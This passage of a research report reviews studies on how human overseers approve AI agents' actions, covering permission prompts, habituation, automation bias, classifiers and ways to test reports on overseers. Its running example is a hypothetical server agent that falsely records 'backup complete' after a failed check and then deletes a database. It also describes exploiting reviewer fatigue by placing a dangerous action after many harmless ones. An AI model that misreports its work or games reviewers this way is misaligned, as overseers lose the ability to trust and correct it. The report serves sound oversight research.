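Participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small difference in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that they rejected with the ordinary interface. This result is disappointing for an overseer whose main job is to stop harmful actions. Participants seemed to catch errors faster with the other interface, but the confidence interval for that difference also included zero.

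The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary interface, participants were much less confident when accepting wrong answers than when accepting right ones. An organisation could have used that difference to send doubtful approvals to a second reviewer. With the new interface, the difference disappeared, and average confidence was slightly higher for wrong answers. The study was small, and the confidence interval for the increase in confidence after missed errors only just excluded zero, but such an increase would be harmful enough to take the result seriously.

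The green ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The annotations followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly wrote in its trace that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a tick. For the server agent, such an interface could show a green tick next to "The copy has passed its check" because the agent wrote "backup complete". The researchers made the annotations by hand, so the study did not test whether software could produce them.

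The tasks in this study were questions with a right answer, and none required participants to judge whether an action was safe. Participants could also search the web and solve the problem themselves, whereas an overseer cannot try out a deletion before approving it. But an overseer may have a precise rule to apply, which could make some judgements easier than deciding whether an agent has researched a question thoroughly enough.

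### Finding bugs in an agent

People had more success with a condensed trace when they knew the agent had a bug. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) describes a debugger for coding agents. It shows a run as two parallel conversations, one between the agent program and the language model and one between the program and its tools. A language model summarises each message in one sentence, and the user can open the full text. The debugger also shows how the code changed at different points in the run.

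Twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates took part in a test of the debugger. Half used it, and the other half read ordinary logs in a text editor. Both groups first had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about a run in which an agent kept repeating the same edit. They then had 12 minutes for each of two failed runs to find the bug in the agent program. All three tasks were scored for correctness.

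People understood the first run about equally well with the debugger (median score 67%) and with the logs (64%). For the two bugs, the debugger group succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and the logs group in 2 of 12. The researchers excluded one member of the debugger group from these tasks because of previous experience with the agents.

For each bug, three of five people succeeded with the debugger and one of six without it. Hutter and Pradel report this difference as statistically significant, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.24. The result is promising, though chance could explain it.

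One of the bugs shows why the debugger might help. The agent program failed to apply a code change, although the tool reported success. Users could compare that report with the debugger's independent record of code changes and see that the code had not changed. A shorter version of the same log would not provide that record.

When participants rated their workload, the debugger group reported less frustration, averaging 2.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.4 for the other group. The debugger group also felt significantly more successful on the first task, although they answered the questions only slightly better. As in the Microsoft study, a clearer presentation improved people's opinion of their performance more than the performance itself.

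### Why a reasonable process is reassuring

When participants in Microsoft's second study accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process made sense. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done much the same. A reasonable process is some evidence that an answer is right, but many errors happen when an agent carries out a sensible step badly. In the first study, for example, the agent often opened the right recipe page but didn't scroll down to the relevant section.

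A flowchart of the server agent's run would have the same weakness. It would show the agent copying the database, checking the copy, recording the result, deleting the original and emptying the cache. This looks like a careful backup procedure, but the check failed, and the flowchart wouldn't show that.

Simply seeing that there was evidence also reassured people. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed supporting evidence for every criterion they could think of. Others did not open all the screenshots, or believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something. In the third study, participants often verified the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. In the server agent's run, a reviewer could confirm that the copy exists and the disk has free space without looking at the result of the check.

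Participants also used the process to find errors, so leaving it out would not solve the problem. One noticed that the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child, even though the task required it. A better display would put the result of each important step next to the requirement that depends on it, and let the reviewer open the surrounding steps.

The evidence should also show what the agent did not find. One participant preferred the list of requirements because it revealed missing information, while the flowchart and citations suggested more confidence than the evidence justified. For the server agent, "No passed check appears in the log" would be more useful than another description of what the agent did.

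### What this implies for causal highlights

The red dots that Beer and colleagues put on a counterexample are more like the list of requirements than the flowchart, because they draw the overseer's attention to *delete* and *verified* instead of to a sensible sequence of steps. The Bosch experiment gives some reason to think that such marks help people understand a real violation, but its explanations also contained sentences and expected values, so the marks alone may not explain the benefit.

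A chain of causes is closer to a process summary. "The check timed out, the agent recorded a success, and the safeguard allowed the deletion" is true in the server agent's case, but it would be just as convincing if the counterexample were spurious. An overseer who follows each link may feel that they have verified the danger when they have only checked that the explanation is coherent. The display should list the assumptions behind the counterexample, such as "The deletion tool does not check the copy itself", next to the causes. Participants in the Microsoft studies valued the lists of assumptions, and some used them to find errors.

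Highlights can also discourage people from reading what isn't highlighted. Because red dots mark only the first violation in a run, an overseer who looked only at the dots could fix that violation and approve a plan that still contained another. Also showing the total number of violations could reduce this risk.

It is also unclear which mistakes a highlighted counterexample would encourage. In the Microsoft studies, the agent presented an answer as correct, so people who trusted it too much accepted errors. A counterexample indicates that a plan is unsafe, so overtrust would lead people to reject safe plans. That mistake is usually less harmful than an early deletion, but repeated false alarms could lead overseers to ignore the warnings. None of these experiments gave people a mixture of real and spurious counterexamples or compared a full counterexample with a minimal one, so they don't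 show whether highlighting or shortening the evidence would help an overseer tell real dangers from false alarms.

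## Why do overseers approve without checking, and what reduces it?

Participants in the experiments on explained evidence knew that their job was to judge. An overseer at work often gets a request in the middle of another task, after dozens of similar ones, and may rubber-stamp it, approving it without examining the evidence. This differs from overreliance, which is accepting an automated output that is wrong. An overseer who approves the server agent's deletion unread on a day when the check passed has rubber-stamped it, but the database is safe. Overreliance would be reading a false report of "backup complete" after a timeout, believing it and approving the deletion.

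*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behaviour, not an attitude. A person can distrust an agent and still approve its requests without checking them, to save time. Telling overseers to be more sceptical is therefore not enough, and the remedy depends on why they approve.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

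In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers used its coding agent, Claude Code, in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked it. The classifier in Claude Code's "auto mode", which replaces most permission prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

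The testers also blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed, while the classifier blocked 800 that the testers approved. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, and the other 110 would have got past both.

These results have serious limits. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. Anthropic was evaluating its own product. It gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers saw only ordinary prompts, so the study doesn't show how well people would do with a condensed report or other improved evidence.

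The 97% approval rate for permission prompts in actual use does not by itself prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if only one prompt in a hundred were dangerous. The planted command is better evidence because the correct response to it was known.

People reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This suggests that they engage more with plans than with single commands, but it does not show that they review plans well. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach or forgot to mention something in their instructions. If 10 of 100 plans were unsafe, someone who rejected 39 at random would still approve about six of the unsafe ones. The server's owner might reject the agent's first plan because it compresses logs they want to keep, then approve a revised plan that still writes "backup complete"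 after a timeout. Measuring how well people review plans would require knowing which plans were unsafe and how many of the unsafe ones were rejected.

### Habituation to repeated prompts

Habituation means people respond less to something the more often they see it. About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. This difference is consistent with habituation, but each tester met only one such command, so the figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

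Software practitioners also describe the effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) reports interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions on permissions, a third said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

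About five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so habituation within the session cannot explain most of the missed commands. The testers may have brought the habit of approving without checking from their ordinary work, but an experiment with people outside the software industry also suggests that showing people fewer prompts is not enough.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action. A second decided only on actions that an automated reviewer passed to them. A third set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action.

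| | Decide every action | Automated review first | Own rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Out-of-scope actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Out-of-scope actions blocked overall | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The third group had the highest approval rate for each of the seven actions, though the first group should have approved the most if only the number of prompts mattered. The comparison is not clean, because the groups differed in several ways and the third group saw prompts only for actions they had set to "ask". Eighteen prompts may also be too few for much habituation, and some people may have been happy to buy the $12 travel insurance that Yan counted as out of scope. Still, there is little reason to assume that people who see fewer prompts will examine them more closely.

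### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Unlike habituation, it can affect an overseer's first decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) distinguishes automation bias from anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

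Following a system that is usually right can be sensible, so the best evidence of bias comes from people who would have done better alone. Buçinca and colleagues reported from a 2021 experiment on AI-assisted decisions that people often follow wrong suggestions when they "would have made a better choice on their own" (quoted in Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*).

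When an agent asks to delete a database, it implies that the deletion is appropriate. An overseer of the server agent might accept this implication because the status file reads "backup complete", but would have objected immediately if someone had shown them the timeout and asked whether the backup was safe.

The Anthropic study cannot show how much automation bias contributed to the approvals, because it had no comparison group that judged the same commands without believing that an AI agent had proposed them.

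### When checking costs more than it seems to save

People may also approve without checking because they don't expect the check to be worth the effort. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea by varying how hard checking was and how much people gained from it. When a task was harder to do without an explanation, people used explanations more and overrelied on the AI less. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and overrelied more. A bonus for doing the task properly also reduced overreliance. Vasconcelos et al. conclude that overreliance is partly "a strategic choice".

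A simple calculation shows how this works for permission prompts. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, q the probability that checking would reveal the harm, L the loss if the action goes ahead, and c the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile if:

p × q × L > c

Suppose one request in 1,000 would destroy ten hours of work, and a careful reader would catch half of those harmful requests. Checking then saves an average of 0.001 × 0.5 × 600 minutes, or 18 seconds, per request. Someone who needs a minute to understand each request loses time by checking. If one in ten of the requests flagged by a monitor would do the same damage, checking a flagged request saves 30 minutes on average.

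This calculation depends on the loss the overseer expects to bear personally. If a mistake would mainly harm customers or another team, the overseer has less reason to check than the organisation would want. The Anthropic testers had nothing to lose, which alone might explain much of their low blocking rate, so the rate may not apply to someone protecting their own production database.

### When an explanation looks like competence

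An explanation can make a recommendation seem more reliable even when the reader does not check it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues studied this (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2020) with 1,626 people who judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered law school admission test questions. An AI system about as accurate as the participants gave them recommendations, with or without explanations.

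Bansal and colleagues found that people working with an AI system did better than people or the system alone, but adding explanations did not improve results beyond showing the system's confidence. The explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations whether they were right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Earlier studies had found that explanations improved accuracy, but they point out that the AI in those studies was more accurate alone than with a person, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their scores.

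Showing evidence for both possible answers may reduce overreliance. In a pilot with beer reviews, when the display highlighted only words that supported the predicted answer, a reader could stop at a positive opening and miss the negative ending. Highlighting words for both answers reduced overreliance, but people were less accurate overall than with one-sided highlights. For the server agent, a two-sided display would put "The status file reads 'backup complete'" next to "The log contains no passed check".

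Good presentation can have the same effect as an explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people confuse polished language with reliability, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that readers treat the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. The Microsoft experiment fits this pattern, since its new interface made people more confident about errors they had missed.

The results of Bansal et al. and Vasconcelos et al. are compatible if an explanation's effect depends on whether it makes checking easier. With a link to the output of step 5, the overseer can see the timeout within seconds. A paragraph about the agent's careful backup procedure takes as long to verify as the log itself and makes the agent look competent.

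### What developers say about their own approvals

In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, about 48% of developers said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. But 77% said they check more carefully when a request is to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected.

That is a reasonable way to save effort, but it may direct attention to the wrong step. The server agent's decisive mistake is a one-line write to a status file, which looks harmless and expected. The deletion would attract more attention, but by then the status file already contains the false report, so an overseer who checked it before approving the deletion would be wrongly reassured.

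People who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, November 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant.

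Knowing about the risks was not associated with closer review either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavier users hear of more incidents and also approve more freely. This suggests that warnings and awareness training would be a weak remedy, though it doesn't show that awareness causes carelessness.

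Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Both surveys rely on volunteers' self-reports, so it could also be that people who like to look at details tend both to inspect diffs and to review requests closely.

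### Letting classifiers decide routine cases

The strongest argument for classifiers is that many actions would otherwise get no review at all. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Classifiers are also not subject to fatigue, and in the study the classifier's blocking rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. If people see only the few cases the classifier can't settle, they have more reason to examine each one.

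Real sessions provide some support for this. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a language model graded the harm, and people who choose auto mode may do different work.

The main objection is that a classifier can lack the facts that make an action safe or unsafe. Its input may not show whether the old database is the only copy or a scratch file, and the agent's "backup complete" could mislead it as easily as it could mislead a person. When Apollo Research, an outside tester, attacked auto mode with synthetic failures, the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These attacks were designed to find its weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary use may be much lower, but a kind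 of failure that the classifier misses could affect every user at once.

Classifiers also leave the hardest decisions to people, who may still rubber-stamp them. In Yan's experiment, the automated reviewer passed all seven out-of-scope actions on to participants, who approved 46% of those requests. Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice makes sense if people pay more attention to rare and important requests, but neither study tested that.

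### Rationing human attention

If each request uses up some of an overseer's attention, asking about everything can make people miss more dangerous actions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this idea in June 2026 with a simulation. A program gives each of 125 agent actions a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability:

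r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of actions reviewed so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The share caught then falls to half by the 50th review and to one in five by the 65th, where it stays. Reviewing even a harmless action makes the reviewer less reliable later.

| Capacity C | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if all are reviewed |
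|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the model, an attacker could also exploit fatigue by placing a dangerous action after many harmless ones. Suppose 50 harmless actions come first and the program sends 88% of them to the reviewer. When the dangerous action arrives, the reviewer has already handled 44 requests, 19 more than their capacity of 25, and misses it about 40% of the time. If the program sends only 26% of the harmless actions, the reviewer has handled 13 requests and is still fully reliable.

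These numbers follow from an assumed fatigue curve, as Turan says, and no human reviewers took part. One person labelled the actions, and two-thirds of them were dangerous enough to require approval or blocking, a far higher share than an overseer would normally see. The best review rates in the table therefore shouldn't guide a real system.

The model's assumption that a fresh reviewer is 100% reliable matters even more. The Anthropic testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. If real overseers resembled those testers, keeping them fresh would raise the share of dangerous commands they stopped from about 5% to 17%, and they would still approve most of them. Rationing is more promising if people also learn that a request means something is probably wrong, because this raises the expected benefit of checking.

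### Showing effects instead of commands

Many approval prompts lack the information that even an attentive user needs to make a good decision. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. Problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt did not give users enough information to judge the action; some reports involved both. We can't tell from public reports how common such failures are.

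In one of their examples, an agent asks to run "cargo build", a routine command that compiles a program. The project depends on a malicious package, whose build script reads the user's private login key and changes the command-line settings. The prompt shows only the build command. Reading it carefully would not reveal the harm, so q in the earlier calculation is close to zero, and approving the command unread is hardly worse than approving it after careful study.

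Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that records what commands actually do. It holds an agent's changes in a separate area, shows the user which files the agent created, changed or deleted, and makes the changes permanent only after the user accepts them. It also asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files, because nobody can undo reading a secret. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as agents without it and interrupted users less.

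This approach has a clear advantage over a better prompt because mistakenly approving a command no longer causes permanent damage to files. But these results do not show whether people judge the final list of changes correctly. They could accept a long list as automatically as they approve commands.

For the server agent, YoloFS would keep the old database until the owner accepted its deletion. The list would show the deletion and the changed status file, but not that the backup check had timed out. The deletion would not free any disk space until accepted, so an owner with a nearly full disk would have a reason to accept it quickly. Overseers therefore need to see effects and causes together, for example as "Deletes the old database. The last check of the copy timed out."

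### Requiring a judgement first

Cognitive forcing measures make overseers think before they can proceed, for example by withholding the AI system's recommendation until they have given their own. This counters anchoring because people cannot defer to a recommendation they haven't seen. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found that such measures reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations did. Ghosh and colleagues add that people often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome.

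Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study in which 373 people used AI advice to assess the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias that the advice introduced, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need such measures most.

Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing questions on plans. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify assumptions behind steps of the plan. A second had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered neither.

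The experiment gives no good reason to think that either question is better than none. The paper describes the question about assumptions as the most effective at reducing overreliance, but the group that answered it did significantly better only when compared with the group that had the what-if question. Its overreliance was not significantly lower than that of the group without questions. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the group without questions.

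The what-if question may still suit the server agent better than it suited the writing tasks. The plans in those tasks had a missing, irrelevant or unsuitable step, whereas the server agent's plan fails only when a particular step goes wrong. An overseer who had to answer "What does the agent do if the check in step 5 times out?" would be looking directly for the flaw.

Another option is to show the overseer the output of step 5 and ask "Has the copy passed its check?" before revealing the model checker's verdict. If the overseer says yes and the checker reports a violation, one of them is wrong and someone should investigate. This could expose a spurious counterexample as well as an unsafe plan, because the overseer would not start by assuming the checker was right.

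Such questions take time, and overseers who had to answer them for every command would soon click through them too. Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding friction only at strategic points, and also rotating overseers and training them to recognise fatigue. For the server agent, the deletion is the natural place to require a judgement, because it is the only step in the plan that could permanently destroy the data.

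## How should a condensed report be tested on overseers?

A checklist could confirm that a report shows the result of the backup check and asks the overseer a question before the deletion, but not whether overseers then decide correctly. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) describes the same problem for the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while tests with real overseers take a lot of resources. Such tests seem worth the resources for irreversible actions such as deletions, but a badly designed test can lead to the wrong report being chosen.

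### Counting both kinds of mistake

An overseer who receives a flagged plan can be right either by stopping an unsafe plan or by clearing one that the checker flagged wrongly.

| | The plan is unsafe | The plan is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer stops it | Hit | False alarm |
| Overseer clears it | Miss | Correct clearance |

A false alarm in this table is the overseer's mistake of not correcting the checker when it wrongly flags a safe plan.

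A test has to measure both the hit rate (the share of unsafe plans that overseers stop) and the false-alarm rate (the share of safe plans that they stop), because an overseer who stops every plan has a perfect hit rate. In *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, for example, Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024) showed difficult pairs of fingerprints to 44 professional examiners and 44 novices. The examiners recognised 77% of the matching pairs and the novices 70%. But the novices also declared a match for 52% of the non-matching pairs, compared with 12% for the examiners. A test with only matching pairs would have shown little difference in skill.

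Overall accuracy can also mislead, as *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues. Suppose half of the plans are unsafe. Overseers who stop 90% of the unsafe plans and 50% of the safe ones are right 70% of the time. Overseers who stop 50% of the unsafe plans and 10% of the safe ones are also right 70% of the time, but they let five times as many unsafe plans through.

Signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to this kind of work, distinguishes how well people can tell unsafe plans from safe ones and how readily they stop a plan. It assumes that each plan gives the overseer some impression of danger, which is stronger on average for unsafe plans but varies from plan to plan. The overseer stops the plan if this impression exceeds a threshold. The sensitivity d′ ("d prime") is the distance between the average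 impressions of unsafe and safe plans, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and z(0.1) ≈ −1.28. If overseers stop safe and unsafe plans equally often, d′ is 0. Lowering the threshold for stopping a plan raises both rates but leaves d′ unchanged. The fingerprint results give a d′ of about 1.9 for the examiners and 0.5 for the novices.

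The formula doesn't work when a rate is 0% or 100%, which easily happens if one person judges only a few plans. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, avoids this by adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. An overseer who stopped all ten unsafe plans would then have a hit rate of 10.5/11, or about 95%.

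### Choosing between two reports

Suppose overseers judge 100 unsafe and 100 safe plans with report A, and the same number with report B.

| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe plans stopped | 90 | 80 |
| Safe plans stopped | 60 | 20 |
| d′ | 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 | 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68 |
| Share of stops that are justified if a tenth of flagged plans are unsafe | 14% | 31% |

The last row is calculated for 1,000 flagged plans, of which 100 are unsafe. With report A, overseers stop 90 unsafe plans and 540 safe ones, so 90 of 630 stops are justified. With report B, they stop 80 unsafe plans and 180 safe ones, so 80 of 260 stops are justified.

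Report B helps overseers tell safe plans from unsafe ones, but they miss twice as many unsafe plans as they do with report A. Out of the 1,000 plans, overseers with report A stop ten more unsafe plans and 360 more safe ones, so A is the better choice if missing an unsafe plan does more harm than 36 unnecessary stops. If each unnecessary stop wastes ten minutes, those 36 stops waste six hours. Losing a production database could easily do more harm than that. The comparison assumes, though, that overseers would still take report A seriously after hundreds of unnecessary stops.

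An organisation could also keep report B and instruct overseers to stop a plan when in doubt. If d′ stayed at 1.68, a hit rate of 90% would come with a false-alarm rate of about 34%, compared with report A's 60%. That may be too optimistic. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, cite evidence that such inspection tasks are better measured by dₐ, a measure related to d′ that allows dangerous items to vary more than harmless ones. With the value they give for this difference, report B would reach 90% hits at a false-alarm rate of about 46%, which is still lower than report A's, but by about half as much.

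Extra detail in a report may change overseers' threshold for rejecting a plan without making them better at telling safe plans from unsafe ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models review restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. The evidence of the mistake was always visible, but the accompanying account of how thoroughly everything had supposedly been checked varied. With every version, the models together rejected over 99% of the wrong recommendations. But the most susceptible model rejected 58% of the correct ones without an account and 96% with the most elaborate account, while two of the five models barely changed. People may react differently, but a test that counted only correctly rejected plans would not detect such an effect.

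### An experiment with five kinds of report

*Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (Mishra, Karthik and colleagues, 2026) proposes a study in which website auditors would receive a bare verdict, an explanation, or a report linked to evidence. The study would measure how often they reject wrong findings and reproduce real problems, and how much effort this takes. An experiment on agents' plans could also test the full trace and a shortened one.

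| Format | What the overseer would see for the server agent |
|---|---|
| Verdict alone | "This plan can delete the old database before the backup has passed its check." |
| Full trace | All seven steps, with the value of every variable |
| Shortened trace | Steps 5, 6 and 7 with their results |
| Causal explanation | "The check timed out, but the agent still wrote 'backup complete', so the safeguard allowed the deletion." |
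| Linked report | The same explanation, with a link from each claim to its evidence and a list of the steps left out |

Each overseer would use only one format, assigned at random, so that practice with one format could not improve their results with another. Every overseer would also receive the plan and the documentation of the agent's tools, since nobody could recognise a spurious counterexample without them.

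The plans would come in pairs with identical counterexamples. In one version the counterexample is genuine, and in the other it is spurious because the deletion tool, according to its documentation, refuses to delete a database without a verified copy. Each overseer would see only one version of a pair. If overseers relied on the report alone, they would stop both versions equally often, and d′ would be 0 however convincing they found the report.

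Robson and colleagues recommend equal numbers of both kinds of case, which makes both rates equally precise. In real use, unsafe plans may be much rarer, and people are more likely to miss rare targets. A second round in which only a tenth of the plans are unsafe would show how far the hit rate falls.

The experiment should vary several other things:

- **Missing steps.** Some reports would leave out a decisive fact, such as the timeout: "The agent checked the copy, wrote 'backup complete' and deleted the old database." Overseers should notice that the result of the check is missing. If they are as confident as with the complete report, they are probably judging how thorough the account sounds. The verdict alone has no steps to remove, so this applies to the other four formats. The experiment by Chen and colleagues could not test this, because the evidence of a mistake was always on screen.
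- **Time limits.** Half of the overseers would have two minutes per plan and the others as long as they liked. A shortened trace might help only people in a hurry.
- **Confidence.** Overseers would answer on a 12-point scale like the one in the fingerprint study, from 1 (certainly safe) to 12 (certainly unsafe), where 7 or more means "stop". Researchers could then recalculate both rates as if overseers had stopped every plan rated 5 or more, for example. This would test whether report B can really reach 90% hits with fewer false alarms than A.
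- **Reasons.** Overseers would name the problem they had found. Someone who stops the server agent's plan because it compresses logs has scored a hit by luck. Chen and colleagues checked this and found that 98% of their models' hits named the requirement that was actually broken.

Overseers also need the option to answer "cannot tell", because otherwise they have to guess when the evidence is insufficient. How researchers count these answers can greatly change the result. One language model tested by Mishra and colleagues declined to answer in 92 of 250 cases. It found 46 of the 78 known problems, which is 59% of the total but 90% of those on which it gave an answer.

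In real use, an answer of "cannot tell" would hold the plan until someone else had reviewed it, which protects the database but delays the work. Researchers should therefore report how often overseers give this answer for safe and for unsafe plans, and calculate d′ twice, once excluding these answers and once counting each as a stop. In the second calculation, someone who always answered "cannot tell" would have a d′ of 0.

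### Who decides which plans are unsafe?

For invented plans, the researchers can find the right answer by running each plan on a disposable server and forcing the check to time out. People usually have to label plans and traces from real agents. Two papers from 2026 show how the labelling procedure can affect the result.

In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned wrong results. Automatic detectors then labelled each trace, for example by whether the agent had verified a result. One of the researchers reviewed 90 traces while able to see these labels, and for 67 of them confirmed all the labels in a single step. The detector for correct final answers scored 67 out of 67, and all 67 came from these confirmations. Adeniji and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure favours agreement.

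They also had two people label 40 randomly chosen traces without seeing the automatic labels. Both agreed with the detector on every final answer, so the quick confirmations probably did little harm there. But they disagreed with each other on 10 of the 40 traces about whether the agent had verified a result, giving a Cohen's kappa of 0.29 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). An overseer has to answer much the same question about the server agent's backup, so researchers cannot assume that one person's label is correct.

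Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, used a language model to judge whether coding agents had done more than their users wanted. To check these judgements, a person reviewed 30 cases without seeing the model's verdicts or knowing which agent was involved. The reviewer could answer "can't tell", and did so in two cases where it was unclear from the transcript whether the agent had bypassed a file's write protection. Lim and Neo left these cases out of the agreement figures. If the reviewer had been forced to guess, the guesses would have counted as agreement or disagreement despite the missing evidence.

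The person and the model agreed on 25 of the other 28 cases. In all three disagreements, the agent had edited comments or documentation when the user had only asked a question. Any edit to a file counted under the instructions, but the person had assumed such small edits did not matter. The person's written reasons made this misunderstanding easy to find.

The second procedure is clearly the better model, although 30 cases are too few to measure the judge's accuracy precisely. For the experiment on overseers, at least two people should label each plan independently, without seeing the checker's verdict or any of the reports. They need a written definition of "unsafe" and the option to answer "cannot tell". If they still disagree after discussing a plan, the researchers should not score overseers on it.

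### How many judgements are enough?

Suppose overseers judge 60% of plans correctly with one report and 75% with another. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the 5% significance level. The number of independent judgements they need in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 150

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Testing five formats would take about 750 judgements. If the researchers compare the full trace with each of the other four formats, they have four chances of a false positive, and correcting for this raises the requirement to about 210 judgements per group. The Microsoft experiment on a new interface had 48 judgements per interface.

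Detecting a change in the hit rate and detecting a change in the false-alarm rate can require very different numbers of judgements. By the same formula, about 20 judgements of safe plans per group are enough to detect that report B lowers the false-alarm rate from 60% to 20%, but it takes about 200 judgements of unsafe plans per group to detect that B lowers the hit rate from 90% to 80%. A small experiment could therefore detect report B's benefit but not the extra misses.

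Repeated judgements by one person count for less because they tend to resemble each other. A careful overseer is likely to be careful with most plans, and someone who misunderstands the report may misunderstand it every time. If ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same person, then m judgements by that person are worth

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 20 judgements are worth about seven. A group would then need 22 overseers instead of eight to reach the equivalent of 150 independent judgements. However many plans one person judged, they would never be worth more than 1/ρ, or ten.

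The same problem arises when many people judge the same few plans, because the result may depend on what is unusual about those plans. Chen and colleagues collected 4,551 judgements on only 19 tasks, so they used the task as the unit of analysis in their statistical tests. In the fingerprint study, each examiner received a different random selection from a larger pool, which makes it less likely that a few unusual cases determine the result.

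### Planted errors in daily work

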